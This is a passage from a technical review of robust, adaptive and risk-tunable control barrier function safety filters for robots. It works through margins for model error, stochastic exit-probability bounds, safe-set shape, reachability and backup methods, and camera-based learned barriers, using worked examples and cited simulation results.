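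If the motion is rich enough that any change in the parameters would have shown up in the recent data, ν falls to zero and the constraint converges to the oracle's. Control engineers call this condition on the motion persistent excitation.

Gutierrez and Hoagg tested the method on a simulated pendulum with five unknown friction and spring constants, each between 0 and 2.5. The estimate started at zero, so the initial bound ν on its error was 5.6, although the true error was only 0.84. The pendulum had to swing almost to the edge of its safe set, 45° to either side. When the filter and the nominal controller both used the updated estimates, the pendulum came to follow the desired path, and eventually the filter no longer had to intervene. When the filter kept its initial estimate and bound, it repeatedly stopped the pendulum short of the desired angle.

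In another run, the filter used the updated estimates but the nominal controller kept the initial ones. The pendulum did not follow the path, and its motion was not enough to identify all the parameters, so ν stayed above zero. The filter never intervened, so the insufficient motion was due to the nominal controller alone.

A filter can also keep the robot from collecting the data that would make the filter less conservative. For example, air drag grows with the square of speed, so a robot that never drives fast learns little about its drag coefficient. If uncertainty about drag makes the filter limit the robot's speed, the limit may stay in place indefinitely, leaving the robot safe but slower than it needs to be.

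A parameter that changes is more dangerous. Suppose a robot identifies its braking strength while empty and then picks up a heavy load. By then ν may be close to zero, and the method cannot raise it again, so the filter would have almost no margin for the model error the load introduces.

### Margins that follow the tracking error

A filter may not need the true parameters if the machine behaves like a model whose equations are known. In model reference adaptive control, a controller compares the machine with such a reference model and adjusts itself to make the machine follow it. The difference between their states, the tracking error, tends to zero even if the parameter estimates never become correct.

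Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, set the margin using the difference between the reference model's h and the machine's. Their filter changes the command sent to the reference model so that the model's h stays larger than this difference. If the model's h is 0.5 and the machine's is at most 0.3 lower, the machine's h is at least 0.2. As the tracking error vanishes, the margin shrinks to a small value δ that the designer chooses.

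The method needs no persistent excitation, but it requires the machine to be linear apart from the unknown part, and the motors to be able to cancel the error directly. The parameters must be constant and lie within known ranges. The safe set must also be wide enough for both the model and the machine to turn away from its edges while their states still differ. The proof rules out regions narrower than the largest tracking error that the initial uncertainty could cause.

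Fisher and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated 1.1 kg mass attached to a spring and a damper. The desired path led into a circular pillar and stopped there. The true spring constant was 1.2 N/m, but the filters were given only a range of 0 to 3 N/m, and the damping was equally uncertain. The largest possible tracking error was 1.41, below the limit of 2.00 set by the shape of the safe set. Two earlier adaptive filters kept the mass at a distance from the pillar that depended on the assumed ranges. With the new filter, the mass stayed closer from the start and moved towards the pillar as the tracking error fell.

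A second version of the filter works when the mass is also unknown and drops the requirement on the width of the safe set. It uses an ideal correction far from the boundary, a worst-case correction close to it and a blend of the two in between. Near the end of the simulation, the state crossed the narrow blending zone within a single time step, and the command chattered. Shorter time steps removed the chattering, as did set membership identification, which narrows the parameter ranges by discarding values that the data rule out.

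The theorem guarantees that the extra buffer disappears after a finite time, but sets no limit on how long that takes. A robot that stands still for an hour may track its model perfectly and still have poor parameter estimates, so the mismatch can appear at its first fast manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues leave limits on motor force to future work, so the proof does not cover a machine whose motors are too weak to apply the correction.

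*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, March 2026) replaced the buffer with an explicit formula for the margin. The formula uses limits on how much h and ḣ can differ for a given difference between the machine and its model. Part of the margin is proportional to the tracking error and falls to zero when that error does. The rest depends on the sizes of the machine's state and the reference command, multiplied by fixed bounds on the parameter errors, so it remains even when tracking is perfect.

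A simulated drone with errors in both its dynamics and its motor strength flew around a spherical obstacle. Two filters without robust margins let the drone hit the obstacle. Two earlier adaptive filters kept it safe but made its path oscillate, because the controller and the filter adapted at the same time and counteracted each other. The new filter gave a smoother path. However, two terms in the constraint of the published optimisation problem have the opposite sign from those in the inequality used in the proof. If the simulation used the constraint as printed, it did not test the condition that the theorem requires.

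### Error models learned from data

When neither the rate of change nor the form of the error is known, a designer can fit a general model to recorded motion. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every state. The filter uses the estimate as ê and a multiple of the standard deviation as Δ. The standard deviation is small near the recorded data and grows farther away, so the filter keeps little margin near the data and becomes more cautious as the state moves away from it.

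Estimating the error replaces the worst-case bound with a smoothness assumption, namely that the real error varies from state to state in a way consistent with the statistical model. If this assumption is true, the guarantee holds with high probability. Alan and colleagues note that other learning methods typically rely on a Lipschitz constant for the error.

Suppose the floor's drift in the wall robot example varies by at most 0.1 m/s per metre. If the robot has measured the drift at every metre along its path, it is never more than half a metre from a measurement, so its estimate is off by at most 0.05 m/s. If it has never been within two metres of the wall, its estimate there could be off by 0.2 m/s, as much as the original worst-case bound. The robot can reduce the margin by taking new measurements as it approaches, but only if it updates its model while moving.

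Assuming smoothness is risky where surfaces change. On Das and Burdick's slope, the grip changed abruptly at the edge of each carpet patch. A smooth model fitted to the bare slope could have low estimated uncertainty a few centimetres from the carpet and be wrong as soon as one track touched it. An observer would detect the change, but only after its usual lag. The two methods can be combined, with the learned model supplying the estimate and the observer correcting the remaining error.

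A designer can also train a neural network to set the margin. In simulation, the robot moves towards the boundary many times, with its mass, friction and motor strength randomized for each run, and the network learns how much margin each situation needs. Engineers have trained a margin this way for a hopping robot, whose filter used a much simpler model than the robot's real dynamics. The method needs no formula for the error, but the real robot must resemble the simulated ones. If its foot slips in a way that none of the simulations included, the learned margin may be too small.

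## Accepting a stated risk in exchange for room

An observer can cancel a lasting error, such as a steady drift, but not one that changes at random from one step to the next, such as a gust, a slip on rough ground or sensor noise. A worst-case margin covers random errors too, but it must allow for the rarest extreme at every step.

Suppose the floor under the wall robot shakes instead of drifting. Ten times a second, the filter updates and the floor takes a new random speed from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 m/s. The floor's speed towards the wall exceeds 0.2 m/s about once an hour, and even then the robot moves only about 2 cm before the next update. With a gain of 2, a margin of 0.2 m/s still keeps the robot about 10 cm from the wall all the time. A margin of 0.082 m/s, which covers 95 per cent of updates, would let it settle about 4 cm away.

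Worst-case analysis also does not account for how random errors partly cancel. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, use a one-dimensional example in which h keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step and a random disturbance between −1 and 1 is then added. If every disturbance were −1, h would sink towards −100. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, h varies around zero with a standard deviation of only about 4.

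Some noise, such as normally distributed noise, has no upper limit, so no finite margin covers every disturbance. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that under such noise a system eventually leaves any bounded safe set, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. A guarantee must therefore state the probability of staying safe over a given length of time.

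### One step and a whole run

In discrete time, the barrier condition is h(x_{k+1}) ≥ a·h(x_k), where k counts the steps and a lies between 0 and 1. For the wall robot, a is 1 − αT, or 0.8 with a gain of 2 and ten updates a second. A chance constraint lets this condition fail with a small probability δ at each step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

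P(h(x_{k+1}) ≥ a·h(x_k)) ≥ 1 − δ

The robot's owner is more likely to care about the exit probability, the chance that h becomes negative at any point during a run. If the chance constraint holds at every state in the safe set, the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, this bound is about 12 per cent, so up to 88 per cent of runs could fail without violating the guarantee. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5 per cent requires δ to be about 0.26 per cent for 20 steps and about 0.005 per cent for 1,000.

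The bound is loose because a robot can violate the barrier condition without leaving the safe set. On the shaking floor, with the margin of 0.082 m/s, the condition fails at 5 per cent of the steps near the wall. Over 1,000 steps, (1 − δ)^K is practically zero, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. But the robot's distance from the wall averages 4.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, and its chance of touching the wall over those steps is below 1 in 2,000.

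### A bound for the whole run

In 2023, Cosner and colleagues bounded the exit probability directly. They assumed that h never exceeds some number M and that the filter keeps the expected next value of h at or above a times the present one:

E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ a·h(x_k)

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a random quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. For example, a gambler playing a fair game without credit has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding more than ten times the starting sum.

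To apply the inequality, define

W_k = M/a^K − h(x_k)/a^k

Up to step K, W is never negative, because h is at most M and 1/a^k is at most 1/a^K. It does not rise on average, because dividing the assumption by a^(k+1) shows that h(x_k)/a^k does not fall on average. If h becomes negative at any step, W exceeds M/a^K. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most W₀ divided by M/a^K, which gives

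P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − a^K·h(x₀)/M

The theorem in the 2023 paper also covers exits from an enlarged safe set and filters that miss the expectation condition by a constant. It reduces to this formula when the enlargement and the constant are both zero.

For a 100-step run that starts at h = M, the bound is about 63 per cent with a = 0.99 and 10 per cent with a = 0.999. If the run starts at M/2, the bound is 55 per cent with a = 0.999 and cannot fall below 50 per cent for any a.

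These figures may have little to do with the real risk, because the formula doesn't include the size of the noise. Without noise, h can never become negative, but the bound for a = 0.99 is still 63 per cent. Raising a lowers the bound but makes the filter more restrictive. At 100 updates a second, a = 0.99 gives the wall robot a gain of 1, and a = 0.999 gives it a gain of 0.1. A robot approaching at 1 m/s would then start slowing 10 m from the wall instead of 1 m. Cosner and colleagues call the bound quite conservative compared with their simulations.

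The 2024 paper replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which takes the size of the noise into account. It needs the largest amount D by which h can fall below its expected value in one step, and a limit s on the standard deviation of h after one step. It does not need M, so it also works when h is a distance with no upper limit. The bound is

P(exit within K steps) ≤ (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²)·e^λ, with λ = a^K·h(x₀)/D and ξ² = K·s²/D²

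For h(x₀) = M = 10, a = 0.99, K = 100 and D = 1, the newer bound is 3 per cent when s is 0.1, 27 per cent when s is 0.2 and 77 per cent when s is 0.5. The older formula gives 63 per cent in each case, so the newer bound is tighter for the first two values of s and looser for the third. Cosner and colleagues derive a range of values in which the newer bound is always at least as tight.

*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) studies affine and quadratic barrier functions because most earlier bounds on the exit probability required h to be bounded. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) builds the risk tolerated over a whole run into the design of the barrier function. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025)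 derives upper limits on the probability of staying safe. If such a limit is close to the guaranteed probability, the stated risk is real and a better proof would not reduce it much.

### Choosing the risk

In a risk-tunable filter, the designer sets the failure rate δ and the filter computes the margin, which also depends on how much the designer knows about the noise. If only the noise's mean and standard deviation are known, Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. The table compares this margin with those for normally distributed errors. The tail-risk column gives the margins for a stricter constraint, explained below.

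| Risk setting | Chance constraint, normal error | Tail-risk constraint, normal error | Only mean and standard deviation known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

On the shaking floor, the three margins that allow a 5 per cent risk make the robot settle 4.1, 5.2 and 10.9 cm from the wall. The third distance is larger than the original margin's 10 cm, so accepting a risk does not always free space.

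A designer with samples of the error can use the scenario approach, which requires the barrier condition to hold for every sample in a randomly drawn set. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the real error. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Sharma and Sivaranjani, 2023) applied this approach to a simulated quadcopter flying past an obstacle whose position was uncertain. For 99 per cent confidence, a risk of 10 per cent per step required 216 samples and a risk of 0.1 per cent required 39,618. The quadcopter made a long detour at the lower risk, while at the higher risk it flew a more direct path and sometimes entered the safety margin around the obstacle.

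The scenario approach is also more cautious than its stated risk requires. The largest of 216 normally distributed errors is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, but a margin of 1.28 standard deviations would be enough to keep the risk to 10 per cent.

Mestres and colleagues compared several such filters on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with 400 runs for each. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, up to 88 per cent of runs were permitted to fail, but far fewer did. A filter that used only the mean and an upper limit on h became infeasible at a noise setting of 0.03, the filter based on Cantelli's inequality at 0.16, and one using 113 scenarios at 0.21. The paper describes this setting as a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another, so the order of the filters is more informative than the numbers. Filters that produced fewer violations generally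 became infeasible at lower noise.

An ordinary barrier function filter consistently let a real robot slide out of the safe set on a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. A probabilistic filter, using 5,000 steps of data from the same course, kept the robot inside the set in four of five runs. This is a clear improvement, but five runs are too few to check a failure rate.

### Limiting the tail

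A chance constraint treats a breach of 1 mm and a breach of 20 cm alike, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for the size of a breach. CVaR is the average outcome in the worst β share of cases. A tail-risk filter requires the CVaR of the next h to be at least a·h(x_k). If the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is not negative, at most 5 per cent of all outcomes can be negative.

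*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) gives the margin for normally distributed errors. At β = 5 per cent, the margin is 2.06 standard deviations, which the error exceeds only about 2 per cent of the time. The paper reports no safety violations in two vehicle scenarios, one with uneven grip and one on a slippery, winding path. This is encouraging, but two scenarios are too few to confirm a rate as low as 2 per cent.

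A fixed β can be too strict in a crowd and needlessly lax in open space. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, start with β near zero and raise it only until the program has a solution, up to a fixed limit. In the narrow passage with 8 cm of clearance on each side, the wall robot's margin can be at most 0.16 m/s. If the floor shook sideways as in the earlier example, the filter would need to raise β to only about 0.2 per cent.

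Because there is sometimes no solution even at the limit, Wang and colleagues also enlarge the safety distance according to how fast an obstacle is approaching, so that the robot starts turning earlier. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead adds a capped slack variable that measures the extra risk at each step. Computing CVaR from samples can also be slow, which is one reason *DiffCVaR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the risk level.

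### Margins from recorded errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors without assuming a distribution. For a 5 per cent risk, the designer uses roughly the 95th percentile of the recorded error sizes, which is the 95th smallest of 99. The next error stays within this margin with probability at least 95 per cent if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

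A robot that enters a new area or changes its behaviour breaks this assumption, so adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin during operation. It widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each one that does not. This guarantees the long-run share of steps in which the error stays within the margin, even if the distribution changes. With a target of 5 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.05, at most 7 of the first 100 errors can exceed the margin, but these could all occur in a row while the robot is right beside an obstacle.

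Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combined this method with estimates of upper and lower error limits that vary with the robot's state, so the margin can be smaller where errors are small. They simulated a mobile robot and a drone passing a round obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise and a target risk of 5 per cent. Without a margin, the mobile robot never completed the task safely and the drone did so in 40 to 45 per cent of runs. With either the new margin or an older conformal one, both vehicles completed every run safely.

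The new margin let the robots pass closer to the obstacle. Under uniform noise, the mobile robot's closest approach in 100 runs was 0.4 per cent of the obstacle's radius, compared with 1.3 per cent for the older method. The difference is small, about half the largest disturbance in one step.

### Whether the stated rate holds

Supporters of these methods argue that worst-case filters guard against adversarial conditions that rarely occur. Sharma and Sivaranjani add that the worst case may be hard to determine, and that the lost efficiency can make a task impractical. Critics reply that the stated failure rate depends on a noise model or on calibration data, and either may be wrong once the robot is in use.

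Even if a noise model describes each step correctly, the risk over a whole run depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Suppose the floor's speed is drawn once per run, from the same normal distribution as before, and then stays fixed. With the margin of 0.082 m/s, the chance of a violation at any given step near the wall is still 5 per cent, but the robot now hits the wall in 5 per cent of long runs instead of fewer than 1 in 2,000. A worst-case margin would cover both cases, as long as the errors stayed within its bound.

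Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger failure with calibration data. They fitted a model to recorded motion, set the margin to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors, and trained new controllers with the filter in place. The margin covered only 3 per cent of the errors on the motion that some of the quadrotor controllers produced.

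The cause was how they had collected the data. The original controller's commands depended almost entirely on the state, so the fit could not separate the effects of the two. For one motor, the model even had the sign of the command's effect wrong. Adding more random variation to the commands during data collection raised the typical coverage on quadrotors to 88 to 96 per cent. Recalculating the margin without improving the model also restored coverage, but made the margin 5 to 13 times larger.

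Kushwaha and Biron recommend testing whole runs instead. They fix the controller and the filter, run 300 new episodes, and accept the combination if at most eight are unsafe. A pass shows with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per episode is at most 5 per cent, without assumptions about the model. All 20 quadrotor controllers trained with one of their two learning algorithms passed with no margin, because they rarely came near a boundary. On a simulated walking robot, the margins that passed cut the average task score from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot had to move slowly.

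The result applies only to the conditions of the test. When Kushwaha and Biron made the three-dimensional quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, it fell below its altitude floor in every episode, even when the filter used a nearly exact model of the original quadrotor. They then repeated the test with a random mix of normal, heavier, lighter and otherwise disturbed episodes. Nineteen of the 20 quadrotor controllers passed, and those in three dimensions mostly had margins two to eight times the original. Up to 16 per cent of the heavier episodes were still unsafe, so someone who always flies with the extra weight could face three times the stated risk.

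## How the choice of safe set adds to the loss

A designer can lose usable space before adding any margin, because the set defined by the barrier function h seldom matches the set of states that are really safe. Many designers choose an ellipse or ellipsoid because one smooth function then describes the whole set and the filter needs only one constraint. But if two robot joints each have a permitted range of angles, the permitted region is a rectangle, and the largest ellipse inside it covers 79 per cent of the area. With six joints, the largest ellipsoid inside the corresponding box covers only 8 per cent of the volume.

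Ellipsoids around obstacles, which are common in tests on robot arms, also exclude free space. For a cylindrical cup 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide, the enclosing ellipsoid with the smallest volume is 17.3 cm tall and 9.8 cm wide. A gripper reaching down over the middle of the cup has to stop 3.7 cm above it, even if the arm's model is perfect.

### How much an ellipse leaves out

The inverted pendulum from the earlier sections lets us directly compare the loss from the shape of h with the loss from uncertainty. Oh and colleagues (2026) limited the pendulum's motor torque to 20 N·m and defined failure as leaning more than 60° to either side. The unknown horizontal force was still at most 2 N. They compared both the original ellipse and a hand-derived barrier with the largest robust invariant set.

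The boundary of that largest set comes from applying full torque against the motion. If the pendulum is at angle θ, in radians, and swings towards the right-hand limit at angular velocity ω, it can stop in time against the worst force if

ω²/2 ≤ 10(π/3 − θ) + 10(½ − cos θ) − (√3/2 − sin θ)

The three terms come from the motor, gravity and the unknown force. Integrating this formula and those for the other sets gives each set's area in the plane of angle and angular velocity. The table also shows how fast the pendulum may swing through the upright position.

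| Safe set | Area (rad²/s) | Share of largest robust set | Speed limit when upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ellipse | 0.45 | 3.5% | 0.5 rad/s |
| Barrier derived by hand | 3.2 | 25% | 1.0 rad/s |
| Original ellipse, stretched to reach 60° | 6.0 | 46% | 1.8 rad/s |
| Largest robust set | 13.0 | 100% | 3.0 rad/s |
| Largest set with no unknown force | 14.0 | 108% | 3.3 rad/s |

The unknown force removes about 7 per cent of the largest possible set. Using the original ellipse then removes more than 96 per cent of what remains, before any margin is added.

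That comparison is unfair because the ellipse came from a problem without the 60° limit and reaches only 16.5° to either side. It is fairer to stretch the ellipse until it touches 60°, and the motor is still strong enough to hold the pendulum inside it. But even the stretched ellipse leaves out seven times as much area as the unknown force does.

The hand-derived barrier has a different weakness, which is that its formula treats swings towards the limit and away from it alike. At 45° to one side, the pendulum can safely swing back towards upright at up to 5.4 rad/s because it has 105° in which to stop, but this barrier allows only 0.6 rad/s.

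### Treating the error as an opponent

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of relying on a guess at its shape. In discrete time, it looks for a value V(x) that satisfies

V(x) = min{m(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state)}

Here m(x) is the current safety margin, such as 60° minus the angle of lean, and u is the command. The opponent described earlier chooses the disturbance d after seeing u. A computer sets V = m at every grid point, then applies the rule repeatedly until the values converge. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set.

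Model error enters this calculation through d, so the designer does not need a separate formula for σ. However, the grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points, while a machine with six state variables needs a trillion. Derajić points out that each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a mobile robot would have to repeat the calculation whenever it detected a new obstacle.

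The controller for this value function never lets the robot approach a wall. Choi and colleagues removed this restriction by multiplying the margin s seconds ahead by e^(γs). A small margin in the future then counts for as much as a larger one now, so the robot may move closer. The multiplier never changes a margin's sign, so the safe set is the same for every γ. The resulting function satisfies a barrier condition with gain γ. Its quadratic program has a solution within the motor limits wherever the function has a gradient in the safe set.

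A simulated vehicle with limited acceleration and an unknown drift reached its target with γ = 0.5 but not with lower values.

A filter that guarantees safety indefinitely can also keep a robot out of space it could safely use during its task. In another simulation by Choi and colleagues, a car had to pass obstacles and reach a goal within a fixed time. A filter that guaranteed safety only for that period let the car do so, while one that guaranteed safety indefinitely kept it from reaching the goal.

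### Building the set from a fallback manoeuvre

Backup methods avoid the grid by checking one manoeuvre. The designer supplies a fallback controller, such as "brake to a stop", and a small terminal set in which that controller can keep the machine safe. The filter predicts the machine's path under the fallback for T seconds. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, define the barrier as

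h(x) = min{smallest value of h_C along the path, h_S at the end of the path}

where h_C is positive as long as the machine meets the original safety requirement, and h_S is positive inside the terminal set. A state therefore belongs to the safe set if the fallback gets the machine from there to the terminal set without an accident.

For a robot approaching a wall at speed v from distance D, a fallback that brakes with deceleration b gives the barrier function h = D − v²/(2b). The resulting safe set is the largest possible if b is the full strength of the brakes. With a suitable gain, the quadratic program always has a solution inside the set, because the fallback command satisfies every constraint. Chen and colleagues found that in many practical problems a good fallback brings the set close to the largest one.

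A poor fallback can rule out many more safe states than model uncertainty does. Suppose a robot travelling at 4 m/s towards a post can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction and has to move 20 cm sideways to clear it. Braking to a stop takes 4 m, while swerving takes 0.45 seconds, during which the robot travels 1.8 m. If the fallback can only brake, the filter rules out every state between 1.8 and 4 m from the post at that speed, even with open floor on both sides.

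*OcclusionCBF* (2026) lists two typical fallback controllers: one that keeps the lane with limited steering and one that drives the system towards a designated recovery area. The designer can also enlarge the terminal set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) does this by optimising over polynomials, and extends the fallback controller to match.

To handle model error, *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) requires the fallback to keep the machine in the terminal set under every allowed disturbance, which may require a smaller terminal set. It then tightens the constraints along the predicted path to cover the possible difference between predicted and true motion.

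In the wall example, suppose the robot can brake at 2 m/s² and is driving at 2 m/s on a floor that may carry it forward at up to 0.2 m/s. The fallback has to stop the robot relative to the floor and then reverse it at 0.2 m/s to hold its place. This takes 1.21 m, compared with 1 m on a still floor. Longer manoeuvres need larger allowances, especially in machines such as the inverted pendulum, where small differences grow along the path.

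An observer can reduce the allowance by estimating the current disturbance for use in the prediction. But *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the filter cannot update this estimate along the predicted path, since that would require future measurements. Some tightening therefore remains.

Backup filters can also be conservative without any model error. In their 2026 comparison of these filters, Kim and colleagues point out that the filters test whether the fallback would be safe, even though the nominal controller might be safe without it. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s has to cross a forklift lane 2 m wide, and a forklift will arrive in five seconds. The robot can cross safely but can't safely stop in the lane. A filter called model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow its nominal command until the next update and then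 fall back safely. If the fallback is to stop and updates are frequent, the filter keeps the robot from entering the lane.

A related filter, gatekeeper, searches for the latest safe moment to switch to the fallback. With a three-second horizon, it finds that the robot could cross first and stop on the far side, so it lets the robot proceed. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal command unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more states. The number of additional states depends on the length of the horizon.

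### Rolling out a policy against sampled errors

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So et al., 2025) drops the terminal set and includes model error in the prediction. Its robust policy barrier function simulates any policy the designer chooses, starting from the current state, under N different disturbance sequences. The barrier value is the smallest safety margin in any of these simulations. The filter repeats the calculation at every control step, so the designer can change the model or the disturbance range without retraining.

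The quadratic program also needs the gradient of this value, which is easy to get wrong. If the simulation checks the margin only every 0.1 seconds, the moment of closest approach jumps from one check to the next as the starting state changes. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the checked points and use the curve's extreme value instead.

Without a terminal set, the prediction must be long enough to include the most dangerous moment. On a simulated Segway with no disturbance, a five-second prediction made the safe set too large, and the filter let the vehicle exceed its limits. A ten-second prediction gave almost the same set as a thirty-second one.

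A hardware test used a small Crazyflie quadcopter, which flew along random paths with a circular obstacle placed where the paths were densest. The filter used a simple model in which the command sets the acceleration, and treated every difference between the model and the real drone as a disturbance. A laptop simulated 64 five-second disturbance sequences 100 times a second. With a gain of 5, the drone hit the obstacle on all six paths when the filter ignored disturbances and on none when it accounted for them.

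The filter that ignored disturbances also avoided collisions when the gain was low enough, but the designer could not have known beforehand how low that was. The robust filter was safe at every gain tested. This helps reduce conservatism, because a designer who trusts the barrier can raise the gain to let the drone fly closer. With the other filter, the low gain was also compensating for model error that the filter left out.

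Six paths are too few to establish a low failure rate, and 64 samples may miss the worst disturbance. Knoedler and colleagues drew some samples from the extremes of the range, where the worst case often lies. Like backup filters, the method gives a small safe set when the policy is cautious or clumsy.

### Approximating the value with a neural network

Neural networks can approximate the reachability value for machines that are too complex for a grid. Oh and colleagues train one network to control the machine, another to choose harmful disturbances and a third to estimate Q(x, u, d), the safety value that results from command u and disturbance d at state x. The filter permits a command if

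min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β sets how much of the present value the machine must keep after one step. The method needs a simulator for training but no equations of motion. On the pendulum, the learned set nearly matched the largest robust one, and all 20 test runs from near its boundary stayed safe against a force chosen to defeat that particular filter.

During operation, the filter uses the disturbance network's output in place of the true minimum over d. The proof therefore covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one, and it assumes that Q is correct.

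Derajić limits the effect of learning errors by having the network estimate only part of the value. The value can never exceed the robot's current distance from an obstacle, so it equals that distance minus a nonnegative correction, which for a braking robot is the stopping distance. Because the network learns only this correction, even a badly trained one cannot place a detected obstacle inside the safe set, though it can still underestimate the stopping distance. Derajić trained such barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables and generated the training data by searching over extreme commands instead of using a grid.

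### Why a larger set can mean harder interventions

At the boundary of the largest safe set, the machine may need the full force of its motors to stay safe. A robot approaching a wall at 2 m/s with brakes of 2 m/s² reaches that boundary one metre from the wall. If the filter starts braking there, it has to brake at full strength for one second. If it starts two metres away, it can brake at half strength for two seconds. The robot then takes half a second longer to cover those two metres, but the sum of squared corrections is half as large.

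A smaller safe set can hide this problem because the motors still have spare strength when the state reaches the set's boundary. Enlarging the set uses up that reserve unless the filter also starts correcting earlier. Derajić similarly notes that a larger certified set can reduce conservatism, but that how often the filter intervenes also depends on the barrier's form and the filter's design.

Waiting is riskier still with a learned value, because a small error in that value matters more when the filter has no time left to recover. Oh and colleagues attribute the poor results of the switching filter on their four-legged robot partly to this combination of waiting and a learned value.

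### Filters that work from camera images

Some safety requirements are hard to express as a formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) used a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A simple list of positions and speeds can't describe a soft bag, so the filter used a latent state, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images. A second network predicted how an action would change this state. People labelled images as spilled or not spilled, and reinforcement learning produced an approximate reachability value from those labels.

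An earlier version of the filter switched to a fallback policy when the value of the proposed action fell too low. Replacing the switch with a barrier condition was not enough to make the filter gentler. Because the labels only separate failure from success, the learned margin was nearly flat until it jumped at the boundary, so the filter could not distinguish slightly risky actions from harmless ones until the last moment.

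Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep gradients in the margin during training, which smoothed it without extra labels. They also trained the value on actions from the task policy as well as the safety policy, because a filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions.

In a simulated driving task, the smoother barrier changed the steering command by an average of 1.1 units when it intervened, compared with 2.0 for a switching filter using the same value function. The reported 45 per cent reduction comes from this comparison. The switching filter trained without the smoothing averaged 1.5, which makes the reduction about 27 per cent relative to that filter. These averages exclude time steps when the filter did not intervene, so they measure the strength of the interventions but not their frequency. Both filters with the smoother margin avoided collisions in all 100 runs, while those without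 it were safe in 97 per cent.

The task policy on the real arm had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

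The switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase the number of safe lifts, because the bag stayed on the table each time a spill was avoided. The smoother barrier steered the arm towards a better grasp. From a starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled the sweets, the smoother barrier succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with two for the switching filter.

The second training change also mattered. In a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift, the filter trained without the task policy's actions moved the arm erratically and allowed spills in 20 per cent of trials.

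None of these filters has a formal guarantee, because the latent state, the predictions and the value are all learned. All the remaining failures of the smoother barrier came from one starting position, where the arm did not lift the bag in 60 per cent of trials. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the filter sometimes moving the arm into situations that were not covered in the task policy's training, from which the policy could not finish the task.

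## Safe but stuck: how filters stop a robot from finishing

In an earlier example, the filter stopped a robot at a wall with a door two metres to its left. Control engineers call it deadlock when a robot stays safe but makes no further progress. It happens because the filter removes the part of the command that points into an obstacle and adds nothing to steer the robot around it.

### Where the robot stops

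Suppose a robot on a flat floor controls its velocity directly. A round pillar of radius 1 m stands between the robot and its goal, with the pillar's centre 3 m from the goal. The nominal command is u_nom = −kx, where x is the robot's position measured from the goal and k is 0.25 per second. This command points straight at the goal, with a speed of 1 m/s when the robot is 4 m away.

Let h be the distance to the pillar's surface. Its gradient is a unit vector n pointing from the pillar's centre to the robot, and the barrier condition is n·u ≥ −αh. When the nominal command violates this condition, the filter applies

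u = u_nom − (n·u_nom + αh)n

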